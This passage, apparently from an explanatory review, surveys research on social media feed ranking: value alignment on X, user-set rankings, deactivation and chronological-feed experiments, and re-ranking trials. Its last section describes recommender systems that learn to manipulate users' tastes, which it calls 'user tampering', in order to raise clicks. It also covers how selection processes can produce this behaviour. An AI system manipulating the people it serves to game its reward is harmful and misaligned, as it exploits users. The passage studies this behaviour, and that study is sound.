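They then compared these results with each participant's priorities using a rank correlation, which is 1 if two lists put the values in the same order, −1 if the orders are opposite, and about 0 if they are unrelated. The right-hand column of the table converts each correlation into a rough percentage. This is how often, for two values picked at random, the one the user cares about more also comes out ahead in the posts or the ranking, with 50% expected by chance.

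| Users' values compared with | Rank correlation | User's preferred value ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Posts by accounts they follow | 0.30 | 60% |
| What X's ranking promotes | −0.15 | 45% |
| The same, Democrats | −0.23 | 42% |
| The same, Republicans | −0.04 | 49% |
| The same, Democrats in the replication | −0.20 | 43% |
| The same, Republicans in the replication | 0.04 | 51% |

People therefore follow accounts that moderately reflect their values, but X's ranking slightly favors posts that reflect those values less. This effect is consistent for Democrats and close to zero for Republicans. The replication, also preregistered, found the same gap between the parties but a slightly positive figure for Republicans, so the claim that X promotes what its users don't value is fair only for Democrats.

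The negative figures measure how ranking affects posts from followed accounts, not how well the resulting feed matches a person's values. If someone follows accounts that share their values, X could promote the posts that fit those values less well and still show them mostly posts that match. The figures also exclude posts from accounts the person doesn't follow, which make up much of a For You feed.

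X could produce the party gap without treating Democrats differently. The researchers pooled all participants' feeds to estimate how strongly X promotes each value. The ranking could fit Democrats' values less well because Republicans tend to care more about tradition and rules, the values that it promotes for everyone. The data also come from the last weeks before a presidential election, when people may have argued about politics more than usual.

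Participants thought X's feed matched their values better than the measurements showed. The correlation between their own values and what they thought X promotes was 0.16 among Republicans and 0.03 among Democrats.

### What angry replies teach the ranking

To find an explanation, Epstein and colleagues looked at what users did in the day after the extension copied their feeds. Likes and reposts matched users' values fairly well, with correlations of 0.25 for likes and 0.41 for reposts among Democrats, and 0.22 and 0.28 among Republicans. Replies were almost uncorrelated with users' values (−0.07 for Democrats and 0.06 for Republicans). People mostly like and repost what they agree with, but often reply to argue.

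Only 6.8% of the recorded actions were replies, but X's 2023 code gave a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. Such weights partly make up for how rare an action is. Epstein and colleagues suggest that when a Democrat replies angrily to posts, the ranking learns to show them more posts of that kind, which draw more angry replies.

This explanation fits the data, but little evidence supports it so far. The researchers had 961 likes, reposts and replies from 149 people on posts with value labels. If 6.8% of those were replies, the result for replies depends on about 65 of them. The study also observed people without changing their feeds, and the researchers say the mechanism still needs a causal test.

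Other evidence makes it more plausible. *Crowdsourced audit of Twitter's recommender systems*, a separate study of posts from early 2023, found that the ranking's boost to a post depended more on likes and replies than on reposts and quotes. 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026) quotes Nikita Bier, formerly X's head of product, as saying that the reply predictor was the largest cause of people seeing ragebait, meaning posts that provoke anger.

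Bier added that this was "no longer true". He said X had since given the reply predictor a "15x boost" for friends' posts, which cut ragebait to about a tenth of its previous level. The code X published shows a smaller change, from a weight of 5 to 20. The change could reduce ragebait by letting conversations with friends displace quarrels with strangers, but Bier's post gave no data. If he is right, X has changed the feed since the study.

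In the paper, likes and reposts fit people's values and far outnumber replies. Stanford HAI therefore overstated the finding about replies when it described people as engaging more with posts they object to than with posts that suit them. A ranking trained only on likes and reposts might serve people's stated values quite well, even though it would still rank by engagement.

The cause of the party difference is also unsettled. Epstein told 404 Media that there may be more right-wing content on X for Democrats to disagree with, or that Democrats and Republicans may react differently to what they dislike. In the first case, changing who posts on X could narrow the gap without any change to the ranking.

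### Letting people set the ranking themselves

A questionnaire about someone's values in life may poorly predict what they want from a feed. A nurse who values caring most might open X for football scores and jokes. In *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, Jahanbakhsh, Robertson and colleagues (2026) tested this by giving people control of the ranking.

Their system collects posts from a user's own For You feed, and a language model rates each post from 0 to 6 on the same 19 values. The user gives each value a weight between −1 and 1, and the system ranks posts by the weighted sum of their ratings, much as X ranks posts by a weighted sum of predicted actions. If someone gives caring a weight of 1 and wealth a weight of −0.5, a food bank post rated 5 for caring scores 5, and a share tips post rated 4 for wealth scores −2.

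The first experiment tested whether people could tell a feed ranked by one of their values from a feed in X's order. The researchers used a questionnaire to identify each participant's most important values, ranked about 270 posts by one of them, and showed the top twenty beside X's top twenty, with both feeds unlabeled. The 141 participants picked the feed ranked by the value in 76% of trials, compared with 50% expected by chance. They did best with values that are easy to spot, such as caring (90%), and no better than chance with not upsetting others (47%).

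In the second experiment, 250 people set the weights with sliders. Those who changed one slider recognised the resulting feed 73% of the time. Those who changed several recognised theirs about 62% of the time, and the rate didn't fall much further as they changed more sliders. A feed that balances many values apparently looks less distinctive, even to the person who designed it.

The researchers also examined the 47 people who could move all 19 sliders. Their settings had an average correlation of 0.39 with their questionnaire answers. So people's values in life partly predict what they want to see, but much less well than Epstein and colleagues' comparison would ideally need. The nurse is partly right to want the football scores, but a feed that showed them would look misaligned if judged by the nurse's questionnaire answers.

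The feeds these people designed had almost no relation to X's order. The average correlation between the two rankings was 0.06, which means they put the same post first in 53% of pairs. Correlations for individual feeds ranged from −0.57 to 0.67, so X's order happened to suit some people's settings well and others' very badly.

A correlation near zero shows that the order of posts has almost no relationship to people's values, rather than a negative one. Sorting the same posts alphabetically would probably give a similar figure. All the posts had already passed X's engagement filter, and studying only filtered posts can hide a relationship that exists among posts in general. X might therefore be better than 0.06 suggests at selecting posts that fit people's values from the whole platform, but it does not seem to put those posts first.

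Compared with X's feeds, the designed feeds gained most in concern for others and in openness to new ideas and experiences, and least in status, wealth, tradition and security. This partly matches the finding that X promotes tradition and security and demotes caring. The match is weaker support because the two papers share five authors and both used language models to label posts.

Jahanbakhsh and colleagues found that pleasure and excitement were the most prominent values in X's feeds. Only Epstein and colleagues compared the feed with the posts it could have shown, and they found that tradition and security got the biggest boost. These findings may not conflict, since a value can be common in a feed simply because people post about it often.

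These experiments did not test whether people would keep using the feeds they had designed, or be happier with them. Each participant used the system for one session. People might choose a feed full of posts that express concern for others and find it dull within days. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues recognise that people might also shut out opposing values. They suggest limiting how far a user can depart from the rest of the population on any value, or seeking out posts that express other values but still appeal widely.

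### Do people mean what they say?

When asked about their values, people may describe how they want to be seen. Almost nobody tells a researcher that they want more celebrity gossip. If people state preferences mainly to make a good impression, a ranking that ignores those preferences doesn't wrong its users.

The Twitter audit offers some evidence against this. If its participants had wanted to look respectable, they would presumably have turned down hostile posts of every kind. But the feeds built from their answers kept the attacks on the other party, so the participants were probably answering fairly candidly.

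Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026), in *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, had people design a feed for somebody else to try to reduce the pressure to look good. They first looked for young Americans whose actions and statements differed. Participants had one minute to scroll through eight Facebook posts and react as they normally would. They then saw eight other posts of the same kinds and divided ten coins among them according to how much of each they would want in an ideal feed. Participants gave more coins to posts from reliable sources, but had engaged about equally with posts from reliable and unreliable ones.

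The researchers counted someone as having a gap if they had engaged with low-quality news but given that type of post no more than one coin. Of the 38 people who passed the other checks, 34 met this test. However, an even split would give each post 1.25 coins, so giving one coin is hardly a rejection. The samples of behaviour were also tiny. The study is therefore little use for estimating how common such gaps are, though that was not its aim.

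In follow-up interviews, twenty of these people each chose one of three fictional users (a liberal activist, an undecided free thinker or a young conservative) and built an ideal feed for that user from fifteen posts. Their feeds resembled a ranking by total engagement even less than randomly ordered feeds did. Participants put trustworthy sources near the top and included about as much political variety as the engagement ranking did.

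Kim and colleagues take the last result as a sign that ranking by stated preference needn't produce echo chambers. But they had chosen the fifteen posts to cover both sides, so almost any feed would have contained some variety. Participants also weren't choosing posts for their own use, and people often want better habits for others than they keep themselves. Explaining each choice to an interviewer gave them another reason to seem fair. In the Twitter audit, where people rated posts for their own use in an online survey, the feeds built from their answers contained fewer posts from the other side. Both answers may be sincere, since people may believe that citizens ought to hear opposing views and still not want to hear them in their own free time.

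Four of the twenty people built feeds much like the engagement ranking. Two did so deliberately, because they imagined running a company that needed to keep people on its site. The other two wanted an educational and trustworthy feed but didn't know which sources were reliable, so they picked eye-catching posts by mistake. A feed that followed the choices of people like them would not give them what they said they wanted, and better information about sources would help them more than new controls.

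*Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off* (Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues, 2023), the largest experiment, compared the effects of recommending articles based on people's actual preferences (how much they want to read an article) and their ideal preferences (how much they would ideally want to). The researchers asked 898 people about both and trained a separate model to predict each. They then recommended one news article to each of 6,488 new participants, chosen by predicted actual preference, by predicted ideal preference or at random. Participants said whether they would choose to read the article, but everyone had to read it before answering further questions.

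Articles chosen by either model did better than random ones on every measure. The main comparison used the 2,504 people for whom the two models picked different articles.

| | Chosen by actual preference | Chosen by ideal preference |
|---|---|---|
| Chose to read the article | 52% | 40% |
| Enjoyed reading it (out of 7) | 4.02 | 3.52 |
| Felt better off for reading it (out of 7) | 3.20 | 3.91 |
| Felt their time was well spent (out of 7) | 3.87 | 4.26 |
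| Would use the service again (out of 7) | 3.30 | 3.48 |
| Would pay for the service, per month | $1.84 | $2.19 |

The gap between wanting and valuing persisted after people read the article, which makes it harder to dismiss as an attempt to look good. Those who had just read the article that suited their ideals still felt better off, even though they had enjoyed it less. But someone who has just read an article on personal finance may feel obliged to say it helped them. The experiment measured whether people felt better off, not whether they saved more money.

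The study also didn't test a real engagement ranking. The "actual" model predicted what people said they wanted to read, not what they clicked on. The researchers had selected the ten possible articles because people's actual and ideal preferences for them differed greatly, so the effects would probably be smaller for ordinary news. Even with those articles, the two models agreed for roughly four people in ten.

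What the result means for real feeds depends on whether services owe users what they enjoy or what they prefer on reflection. People enjoyed the articles they actually wanted more, but the articles they ideally wanted better matched their considered preferences and reduced the service's clicks by almost a quarter. Khambatta and colleagues point out that people were willing to pay more for a service that showed the articles they ideally wanted, and were slightly more inclined to return to it. But people were answering questions about an imaginary product after one article, and a company would want to see whether they kept coming back to a real one.

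## What happens to people when the ranking is changed or switched off?

Field experiments can show how people fare after weeks with a different app, which a questionnaire about one article can't. Researchers change the app people already use and then ask how they are doing. These experiments have used three different treatments that public debate tends to lump together. Some researchers have paid people to leave a platform, which removes the ranking along with friends' posts, groups, event invitations and advertisements. Others have moved people to a chronological feed, which removes the ranking and often the quality filters and recommended posts as well. Still others have re-ranked the feed, changing the order of posts but keeping the platform and most of its posts.

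Results from people who leave the app are the weakest evidence about ranking. Someone who feels better without Facebook may have been upset by its ranking, or by family arguments that a chronological feed would also have shown.

### Leaving the app

The largest experiment on leaving a social media platform took place in the weeks before the 2020 US presidential election. Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2025), in *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State*, recruited 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users who spent at least 15 minutes a day on the platform. They offered a random 27% of these users $150 to stay off it for six weeks. The rest got $25 to stay off for only the first week, so that everyone would feel they were in a study about deactivating an account. Over the next five weeks, about 90% of the $25 group used the platform on any given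 day, compared with 15–20% of the $150 group.

Afterwards, participants said how often in the past four weeks they had felt happy, depressed or anxious. Leaving Facebook improved an index of the three answers by 0.060 standard deviations, and leaving Instagram improved it by 0.041. The Facebook effect would move a person from the 50th percentile to the 52.4th on this index. Averaged across both platforms, the change was about as large as if 4 people in 100 had switched from saying they were happy "sometimes" to saying "often".

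The study measured 61 main outcomes, most of them political, so a few will look significant by chance. After a correction for this, the Facebook result is still clearly significant, but the Instagram result is no longer significant. Instagram's effect was largest among women aged 18 to 24, at 0.111 standard deviations, which fits a widespread worry about the app. But Allcott and colleagues had not planned that comparison, and on Facebook, people over 35 gained more.

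These effects are small compared with that of the average psychological treatment, which improves well-being by about 0.27 standard deviations. They are also smaller than the average improvement of 0.11 standard deviations in seven earlier experiments on giving up social media for at least a week, though the largest of those had fewer than 2,000 participants.

Tracking software on some participants' phones showed that those who left Facebook spent 37 fewer minutes a day on it, but only 9 fewer minutes on apps in total. Those who left Instagram moved all of that time to other apps, including TikTok, YouTube and Twitter. The experiment therefore mostly compared Facebook or Instagram with other apps, several of which also rank their feeds by engagement. If every such feed made people equally unhappy, an experiment like this would find no effect.

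Fewer than 1% of the people Meta invited took part, and all who did had agreed to leave the platforms in exchange for $25 a week, so the sample left out the people who value them most. Participants knew what the study was about, and some may have reported feeling better because they expected to.

*The Effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 Election* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2024) found that leaving either platform had little or no effect on people's political views or their opinions of opposing parties, but that those who left took less part in politics, mainly online. People who left Facebook also knew less about general news, though they may have believed less misinformation. A 2018 experiment, however, found that leaving Facebook reduced political polarisation.

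### Using an app more than one wants to

Habit and limited self-control may help explain why people keep using an app even if they feel slightly better without it. *Digital Addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2022) reports an experiment with American smartphone users. People who were paid to use social media less for a few weeks kept using it less after the payments stopped, which suggests that use is partly habit. People who were given a tool for limiting their future screen time used it and cut their use substantially. This suggests that they had trouble controlling their use, because someone with perfect self-control would have no reason to set such limits.

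Allcott, Gentzkow and Song fitted an economic model to these results and estimated that self-control problems cause 31% of social media use. For a person who spends two hours a day on these apps, that is about 37 minutes they would rather have spent on something else. Those minutes correspond to the unwanted items in Kleinberg and colleagues' model of a user with two selves. But the estimate depends on the economic model, and it covers everything that makes apps hard to put down. Even a chronological feed of friends' news, with a notification for each item, might produce some unwanted use.

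People may also stay on a platform because everyone else does. In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2023) asked college students how much they would need to be paid to deactivate TikTok or Instagram for four weeks, and carried out some of the deals so that the answers had real consequences. On average, students wanted $59 to leave TikTok and $47 to leave Instagram while their fellow students stayed. The researchers then asked about a deal in which nearly everyone at the university, including the student, would leave. On average, students would pay $28 for that deal on TikTok and $10 on Instagram.

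The two TikTok figures are compatible because they compare different situations. Using TikTok is worth $59 more to a student than being the only one without it, but a campus without TikTok is worth $28 more to the student than a campus with it. Together, the figures imply that being left out costs a student $87 compared with a campus where nobody has the app. The app is valuable to the student mostly because it makes life worse for those who don't have it.

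This is strong evidence that people's use of an app, or the price they put on their accounts, doesn't prove that the app benefits them. It is weaker evidence about ranking, because the students were pricing the whole platform, and any app that is important to people's social lives could become this kind of trap, however it ordered posts. The students also had to imagine a campus without TikTok, and may have imagined it as better than it would be.

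### Chronological feeds on Facebook and Instagram

Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) tested ranking more directly in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?*, part of the same project with Meta as the 2020 deactivation study. For three months around the election, they gave a random group of consenting Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed and left the others with the usual ranking.

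People with the chronological feed spent much less time on the platforms. They saw more political posts and more posts from untrustworthy sources on both platforms, and fewer uncivil posts on Facebook. But the researchers found no detectable change in political polarisation, knowledge or other main attitudes. They measured largely political outcomes, so the study shows that ranking increases time spent but not whether the extra time is good for anyone.

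Researchers then disagreed about what the usual ranking was. In a letter to *Science*, Bagchi and colleagues (2024) pointed out that Meta had temporarily changed the ranking around the election, as an emergency measure to reduce misinformation. The ranked feed in the study may therefore have shown less misinformation than people saw in an ordinary month. The comparison is still valid because people were assigned to feeds at random, but its result applies only to the ranking used in late 2020. Anyone who cites the study to show that ranking protects people from misinformation is probably citing, in part, the effect of the emergency measures.

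The independent academics controlled the analysis and the text, and Meta could not block publication. But Meta changed the ranking during the experiment.

### Switching X's ranking on and off

On X, users can choose either feed, so researchers can run the same kind of experiment without the company's help. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, randomly assigned 4,965 American users to either the ranked For You feed or the chronological Following feed, and paid them to keep to it for about seven weeks in the summer of 2023. About three quarters had been using the ranked feed beforehand and the rest the chronological one, so the researchers could measure the effect of switching the ranking on separately from that of switching it off.

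| Outcome, in standard deviations | Ranking switched on | Ranking switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement with X | +0.14 | −0.06 |
| Conservative policy priorities | +0.11 | +0.04 |
| Belief that investigating Trump is unacceptable | +0.08 | 0.00 |
| Pro-Kremlin views on the war in Ukraine | +0.12 | +0.01 |
| All policy and news attitudes combined (higher is more conservative) | +0.12 | +0.02 |
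| Partisanship and hostility between parties | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Low well-being | +0.03 | +0.01 |

The first five effects of switching the ranking on are statistically significant, but none of the effects of switching it off is significant at the usual threshold.

Of those who switched to the ranked feed, 25% thought the criminal investigations into Donald Trump were unacceptable, compared with 20% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. Those who switched were also 7 percentage points less likely to think well of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky. The shift seems to have come from Republicans and independents, since Democrats' views hardly changed, but the sample was too small to compare the groups reliably.

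Differences between the feeds could explain this. Posts from news organisations made up 27% of the chronological feed but 11% of the ranked one. Political activists' posts increased from 22% of the chronological feed to 27% of the ranked one, and conservative posts from about 15% to 17%, while entertainment posts increased more than activists' posts did.

None of this shows that the ranking harmed its users. A person who changes their mind about Ukraine may have been misled or may have heard a good argument, and people disagree about which happened depending on their politics. Korinek and Balwit's standard of social alignment may give no answer, because society has no agreed preference about which way opinion on Trump should move.

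The result for well-being is more relevant to users' interests, and the study detected no effect from switching the ranking on or off. Based on a rough calculation from the published figures, any improvement from switching it off was probably no more than about 0.03 standard deviations. So switching to the chronological feed on X almost certainly does less for the average regular user's well-being, over seven weeks, than leaving Facebook did. The estimate for switching the ranking on is less precise because fewer people started on the chronological feed. It is compatible with no harm, but also with a loss of up to 0.10 standard deviations, which would be larger than the effect of leaving Facebook.

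The ranking raised engagement among the people who switched to it, but there was no sign that it made them better off. A defender of the feed might reply that the benefit, like that of a good newspaper, was too small or too specific to show up in answers to general questions about happiness.

### Why switching it off did not undo the change

Removing the ranking did not detectably reverse the rightward shift in people's views attributed to it. The published figures rule out a reversal of more than about a quarter of that shift.

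Gauthier and colleagues attribute this to the accounts people start following while the ranking is on. Those who switched to the ranked feed were more likely to start following conservative accounts, particularly conservative activists. After the seven weeks, their chronological feeds contained 60% more posts by conservative accounts than the feeds of people who had never switched, so turning off the ranking leaves much of its effect on what people see.

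For example, a user might switch to the For You tab in July and repeatedly see posts by an activist she has never heard of. She likes his posts and follows him. When she returns to the Following tab in September, she expects to see only what she chose for herself, but she still sees his posts because she chose to follow him.

The same mechanism might explain why Guess and colleagues found no political effect on Facebook and Instagram, where most users had used ranked feeds for years before the experiment. But nobody has tested the effect of introducing ranking there to people who had never had it.

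Another explanation is that the two groups on X were different kinds of people. The ranked feed was the default, so those on the chronological feed had actively chosen it, and they were older, more educated and more interested in news. Gauthier and colleagues adjusted for these differences and the results barely changed, but they acknowledge that unmeasured traits, such as a desire for control, could still matter. A better test would be to switch the ranking on for a group of newcomers and later switch it off for half of them.

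It is also unclear whether anyone at X wanted this effect. In Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026), the computer scientist Walter Quattrociocchi argues that the shift could be a by-product of ranking by engagement, because the most engaging political posts on X at the time happened to be conservative. Earlier research supports him to some extent, because it found that Twitter's ranking already favoured right-wing posts after its introduction in 2016, long before Elon Musk bought the company. Gauthier and colleagues are more open to the possibility that Musk's preferences played a part, although their experiment ended almost a year before he endorsed Trump.

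Both groups of chronological-feed experiments measure the combined effect of several changes. On X, switching feeds changes the order of posts and also adds or removes posts from accounts the user doesn't follow. The results would look the same if the ranked feed's order were harmless and the posts it recommends from activists did all the persuading.

### Re-ranking the same feed

Re-ranking a feed can isolate the effect of one kind of post. In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, Piccardi and colleagues (2025) asked 1,256 X users to install a browser extension during the 2024 US election campaign. For ten days, the extension moved posts that expressed anti-democratic attitudes or hostility to the other party down the feed for some users and up for others, and left everything else about X the same.

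The researchers used a "feeling thermometer", on which people rate a party's supporters from 0 (very cold) to 100 (very warm). People who saw fewer hostile posts rated the other side about two points warmer, and those who saw more rated it colder by a similar amount. Since only the position of certain posts changed, this is good evidence that the order of a feed can affect how its users feel about other people.

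Two other experiments, both from the 2020 project with Meta, found no detectable effect on polarisation. One removed reshared posts from people's Facebook feeds, and the other showed people fewer posts from sources that shared their politics. One possible reason is that these changes affected broad categories of posts, most of which were not hostile to anyone, while Piccardi and colleagues picked out the hostile ones.

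The longest test came from a competition, *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026), which invited researchers to submit ranking systems that might improve relations between political groups. Judges chose three, and the organisers added two of their own. The test ran from September 2024 to February 2025 with 9,386 Americans. A browser extension applied the five systems to participants' Facebook, X and Reddit feeds, except in a control group that kept each platform's own ranking.

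Two of the systems moved posts up if a language model rated them as compassionate, curious or well reasoned, and one of these also moved insults and outrage down. The third and fourth replaced political posts, the third with posts that challenged stereotypes of Democrats and Republicans, and the fourth with posts that a language model expected supporters of both parties to value. The fifth added articles from 95 credible news organisations. "Re-ranking" is therefore a slightly loose name for the experiment, because three of the five systems also changed which posts people saw.

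Averaged over the five systems, the results were as follows.

| Outcome | Effect |
|---|---|
| Polarisation index | −0.027 standard deviations |
| Gap between warmth towards own and other party | −1.5 points out of 100 |
| General trust in other people | +1.7 points out of 100 |
| Well-being | No significant effect |
| News knowledge | No significant effect |
| Support for partisan violence | No significant effect |
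| Reported experiences on the platforms | −0.038 standard deviations (worse) |
| Time on Facebook | −0.37 minutes a day |
| Time on Reddit | −0.20 minutes a day |
| Time on X | +0.32 minutes a day |

The change in warmth was small, even though it equals two and a half years' growth in US polarisation, which Stray and colleagues put at about 0.6 points a year. With an effect of 0.027 standard deviations, a random person with an altered feed would be less polarised than a random person in the control group only 50.8% of the time. Part of the change also came from people feeling cooler towards their own party, which not everyone would call an improvement.

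The polarisation result could also be luck. The researchers had ten main outcomes, and even if none had really changed, there would be a fair chance that one would look statistically significant. But luck is less likely because all five systems moved polarisation in the same direction, and the average effect is close to those of similar experiments.

Users reported slightly worse experiences. The questions covered whether they had made a meaningful connection, learned something useful, seen something that affected them negatively, or seen something bad for the world. Answers got worse mainly among people who received the added news (−0.068) or the stereotype-challenging posts (−0.064). Stray and colleagues don't know why, but they suggest that news can be upsetting and that some of these systems may have displaced posts that people valued. The system that promoted constructive posts and demoted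 outrage reduced polarisation by 0.042 standard deviations without a significant decline in reported experiences.

The surveys detected changes of 0.027 and 0.038 standard deviations in other outcomes, so any average change in well-being was probably small too. But the experiment tested whether a feed could be better for society, and its designers had not aimed at well-being. It does not show whether a feed built around what users say they value would make them happier after six months.

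The increase in time on X bears most directly on whether feeds do what their owners want. Outsiders changed X's ranking for their own purposes, and people used the site slightly more. X does not seem to have found the ranking that holds people longest, at least on desktop computers in late 2024, so if it wanted to maximise time on the site, its ranking was falling short. Many critics and defenders assume that every platform has already found that ranking, and that any gain for users or society must therefore cost the company money. The assumption held up better on Facebook, where time fell under most of the systems. But the gain on X was only a third of a minute a day, and X may care about something else, such as advertising revenue or whether people return next year.

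Some evidence also comes from Bluesky, a social network that lets outsiders build and run their own feeds. *Redesigning algorithms to intervene on social norm misperceptions during a national election* tested a ranking meant to stop extreme posts from giving people a false idea of what others think. According to a published summary, people perceived social norms more accurately and enjoyed the platform just as much.

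### What experiments on individuals miss

All these experiments changed the app for only a small share of its users, while their friends and the people who write posts carried on as before.

Comparing users who have the ranking with users who don't misses any effect that reaches everyone. Suppose, with invented numbers, that engagement ranking makes politics nastier and so lowers everybody's well-being by 0.10 standard deviations, including that of people who have never opened the app. Suppose it also lowers its users' well-being by another 0.02 through the posts they see. Even a randomised experiment that switches the ranking off for 5,000 users will find only the 0.02 effect, because the 0.10 effect is the same in the treated and control groups and cancels out when researchers compare them.

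A second problem is that people's friends affect the results. A student who quits TikTok while their friends stay misses the conversation about it the next day, so in a trial of quitting, the harm of being left out looks like a benefit of the app. If Bursztyn and colleagues' students are typical, such trials understate how much better off people would be if everyone left together. Stray and colleagues also cite research suggesting that less polarised users share less polarising posts. If so, changing everyone's feed would have a larger effect than changing one person's.

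The effect on writers and publishers may matter even more. If a platform ranked calm posts higher for all users, politicians and journalists would have a reason to write more of them. Stray and colleagues expect this to strengthen the effects they measured. They also note that their extension could not run on phones, where most people use social media.

Experiments could also overstate how much a new ranking improves the feed, because they test it on posts whose authors have never tried to beat it. Once publishers learned that a language model promoted compassion and curiosity, some would fake both. Similarly, chronological feeds favour the most recent posts, so publishers would probably post far more often if everyone used one. An experiment with a few thousand users would not show that increase.

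An experiment's length can also bias its results. Switching ranking off for seven weeks can't undo years of following the accounts it suggested, so the experiment may understate ranking's effects. A short experiment may also overstate the benefit of leaving an app, because the initial relief may fade as people settle into another one. Stray and colleagues say users take about three months to adjust to a new ranking, so early reactions should distort their six-month experiment less than a ten-day or seven-week one.

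One way around these problems is to study whole communities. Facebook opened to American colleges one after another in 2004 and 2005, and *Social Media and Mental Health* (Braghieri, Levy and Makarin, 2022) compared students at colleges that already had it with students at colleges that didn't. Because entire campuses joined together, the result includes the effects of friends and of being left out. The study estimated that Facebook's arrival worsened students' mental health by 0.085 standard deviations, about 40% more than the improvement Allcott and colleagues found when individuals left. That comparison is rough, since students in 2004 differ from adults in 2020. Facebook had no news feed to rank at the time, so the study separates the effect of the platform from the effect of its ranking unusually well.

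## Do recommenders learn to change what users want?

Seven weeks of ranking changed some X users' political opinions, but that doesn't show that the change increased engagement. Stuart Russell makes the stronger claim, in his 2019 book *Human Compatible*, that feeds have learned to change their users because changed users click more. If he is right, some feeds raise engagement in a way their engineers never intended.

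### Russell's argument

The argument has five premises.

1. Feeds typically maximise click-through, the probability that a user clicks on what they see.
2. More predictable users click more, because the system can pick items that it knows they will click on.
3. What a system shows people can make them more predictable.
4. People with more extreme political views tend to be more predictable.
5. The system learns to change its surroundings, including the user's mind, in whatever way brings the most clicks.

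Russell concludes that feeds have pushed people towards political extremes, and he lists the resurgence of fascism among the consequences. His argument doesn't require a clever system. He says these algorithms are not particularly intelligent but directly influence billions of people (quoted in Murray, *Algorithms That Change Us*).

A system that maximises clicks gains from a user who almost always clicks on at least one kind of post. Predictability alone is not enough, because a user who never clicks is perfectly predictable but earns the platform nothing. The reliable clicker might be a political extremist, but might equally be a football fan or a knitter. Russell gives no data in this passage to show that extremists are easier to serve than other enthusiasts. Feeds could therefore change people, as he claims, without making them more extreme.

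The last premise carries most of the weight. Whether it holds depends on how far ahead the system's rewards extend.

### Two visits to a video app

Suppose a user opens a video app twice and sees one video each time. On the first visit, he has a 50% chance of clicking on a football clip and a 30% chance of clicking on a conspiracy video. The football clip leaves his tastes as they were. The conspiracy video makes him curious even if he doesn't click, and raises his chance of clicking on another one next time to 80%. (All these numbers are invented.)

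| First video | Expected clicks, first visit | Expected clicks, second visit | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Football | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Conspiracy | 0.3 | 0.8 | 1.1 |

A short-sighted system, rewarded only for the next click, shows football both times. A far-sighted system, rewarded for total clicks, shows the conspiracy video first, giving up 0.2 of a click on the first visit to gain 0.3 on the second. It would still do this if its reward counted a click on the second visit for less than one on the first, as long as it counted for more than two thirds as much.

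Now suppose the conspiracy video is more tempting, with a 60% chance of a click on the first visit. Both systems show it. The user's tastes change as before, so he clicks more on the second visit, but the short-sighted system chose the video only for the immediate click. Someone watching the user drift towards conspiracy theories could not tell which system had shown him the video.

This example separates three claims that people often conflate when they discuss Russell's argument. The first is that feeds influence people, the second is that they do so in ways that raise engagement, and the third and strongest is that training or testing selected the system because it influences people in those ways. In the version with the tempting video, the feed influences the user and engagement rises as a result, but that gain played no part in the choice of video.

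### How a short-sighted system can act far-sighted

Training a model on the next click seems to remove the incentive to change people. Krueger and colleagues built small tests to check whether it does. In one of them, a learner plays a game against its own previous move. Cooperating loses it half a point now and gains it a whole point in the next round. A learner rewarded only for the current round should therefore never cooperate.

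Ordinary short-sighted learners almost never cooperated. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, an outer process that runs many learners and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Many learners now cooperated, especially in large populations with frequent replacement. Each still learned only from its current reward, but those that happened to cooperate did better over time, so the outer process copied them.

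A/B tests could have a similar effect on a feed. Suppose a company compares two short-sighted models in the two-visit example, one of which shows the conspiracy video first because of a quirk. If the test lasts one visit, the quirky model loses, with 0.3 against 0.5. If it lasts both visits, the quirky model wins, with 1.1 against 1.0, and the engineers keep it without knowing that it won by changing what users want.

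Even without an outer process, a simple short-sighted learner settled on cooperating 80–90% of the time in three runs out of five. It kept an average score for each move and usually repeated its last move, so cooperation tended to follow cooperation, which scored 0, and defection tended to follow defection, which scored −0.5. This made cooperation look about as good as defection, although defecting would have earned half a point more in any given round. A feed retrained on its own logs might make the same mistake by crediting a type of post with enthusiasm that months of similar posts had created.

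Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news recommender. Its users become more interested in any topic that appears at the top of the page, and come back more often if they like what they see there. With the outer process, the models learned more quickly to predict clicks, and users' interests changed faster and further. The mix of users also changed faster, and the audience usually ended up with only one type of user.

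The researchers built the drift into the simulated users, so the experiment can't show that real users drift. It does show that selecting among models can increase the drift without any change to the objective, but this happened only when the models' accuracy was above about 60%. Below that level, selection produced less drift than ordinary training, so a test on a weak model could be falsely reassuring.

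One remedy is to keep moving the models between groups of users, so that no model benefits from the changes it caused. This worked in the small tests but not in the news simulation.

### Learning to polarise simulated readers

Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, studied recommenders trained on long-run engagement. They call it "user tampering" when such a system manipulates users' opinions or tastes to earn more reward later. In their causal model, a recommendation affects a user's tastes, which affect later clicks, which earn reward. If the system can earn more reward by changing users' tastes, it could learn to tamper.

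They define exploiting tampering by comparing a system with an imaginary one, trained by the same process in a world where recommendations don't affect tastes. If the two would ever recommend different things in the same situation, the real system exploits tampering. The far-sighted system in the two-visit example does, because it shows the conspiracy video first and its imaginary counterpart would show football. With the user's tastes fixed, starting with the conspiracy video would earn only 0.3 + 0.5 = 0.8 clicks. In the version with the tempting video, both systems would show the conspiracy video, so the real one isn't exploiting tampering.

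This definition is broad enough to cover behavior that few people would call manipulation. For example, a system that learned not to repeat a joke because repetition bores people would meet it, since the system would behave differently in a world where nobody got bored.

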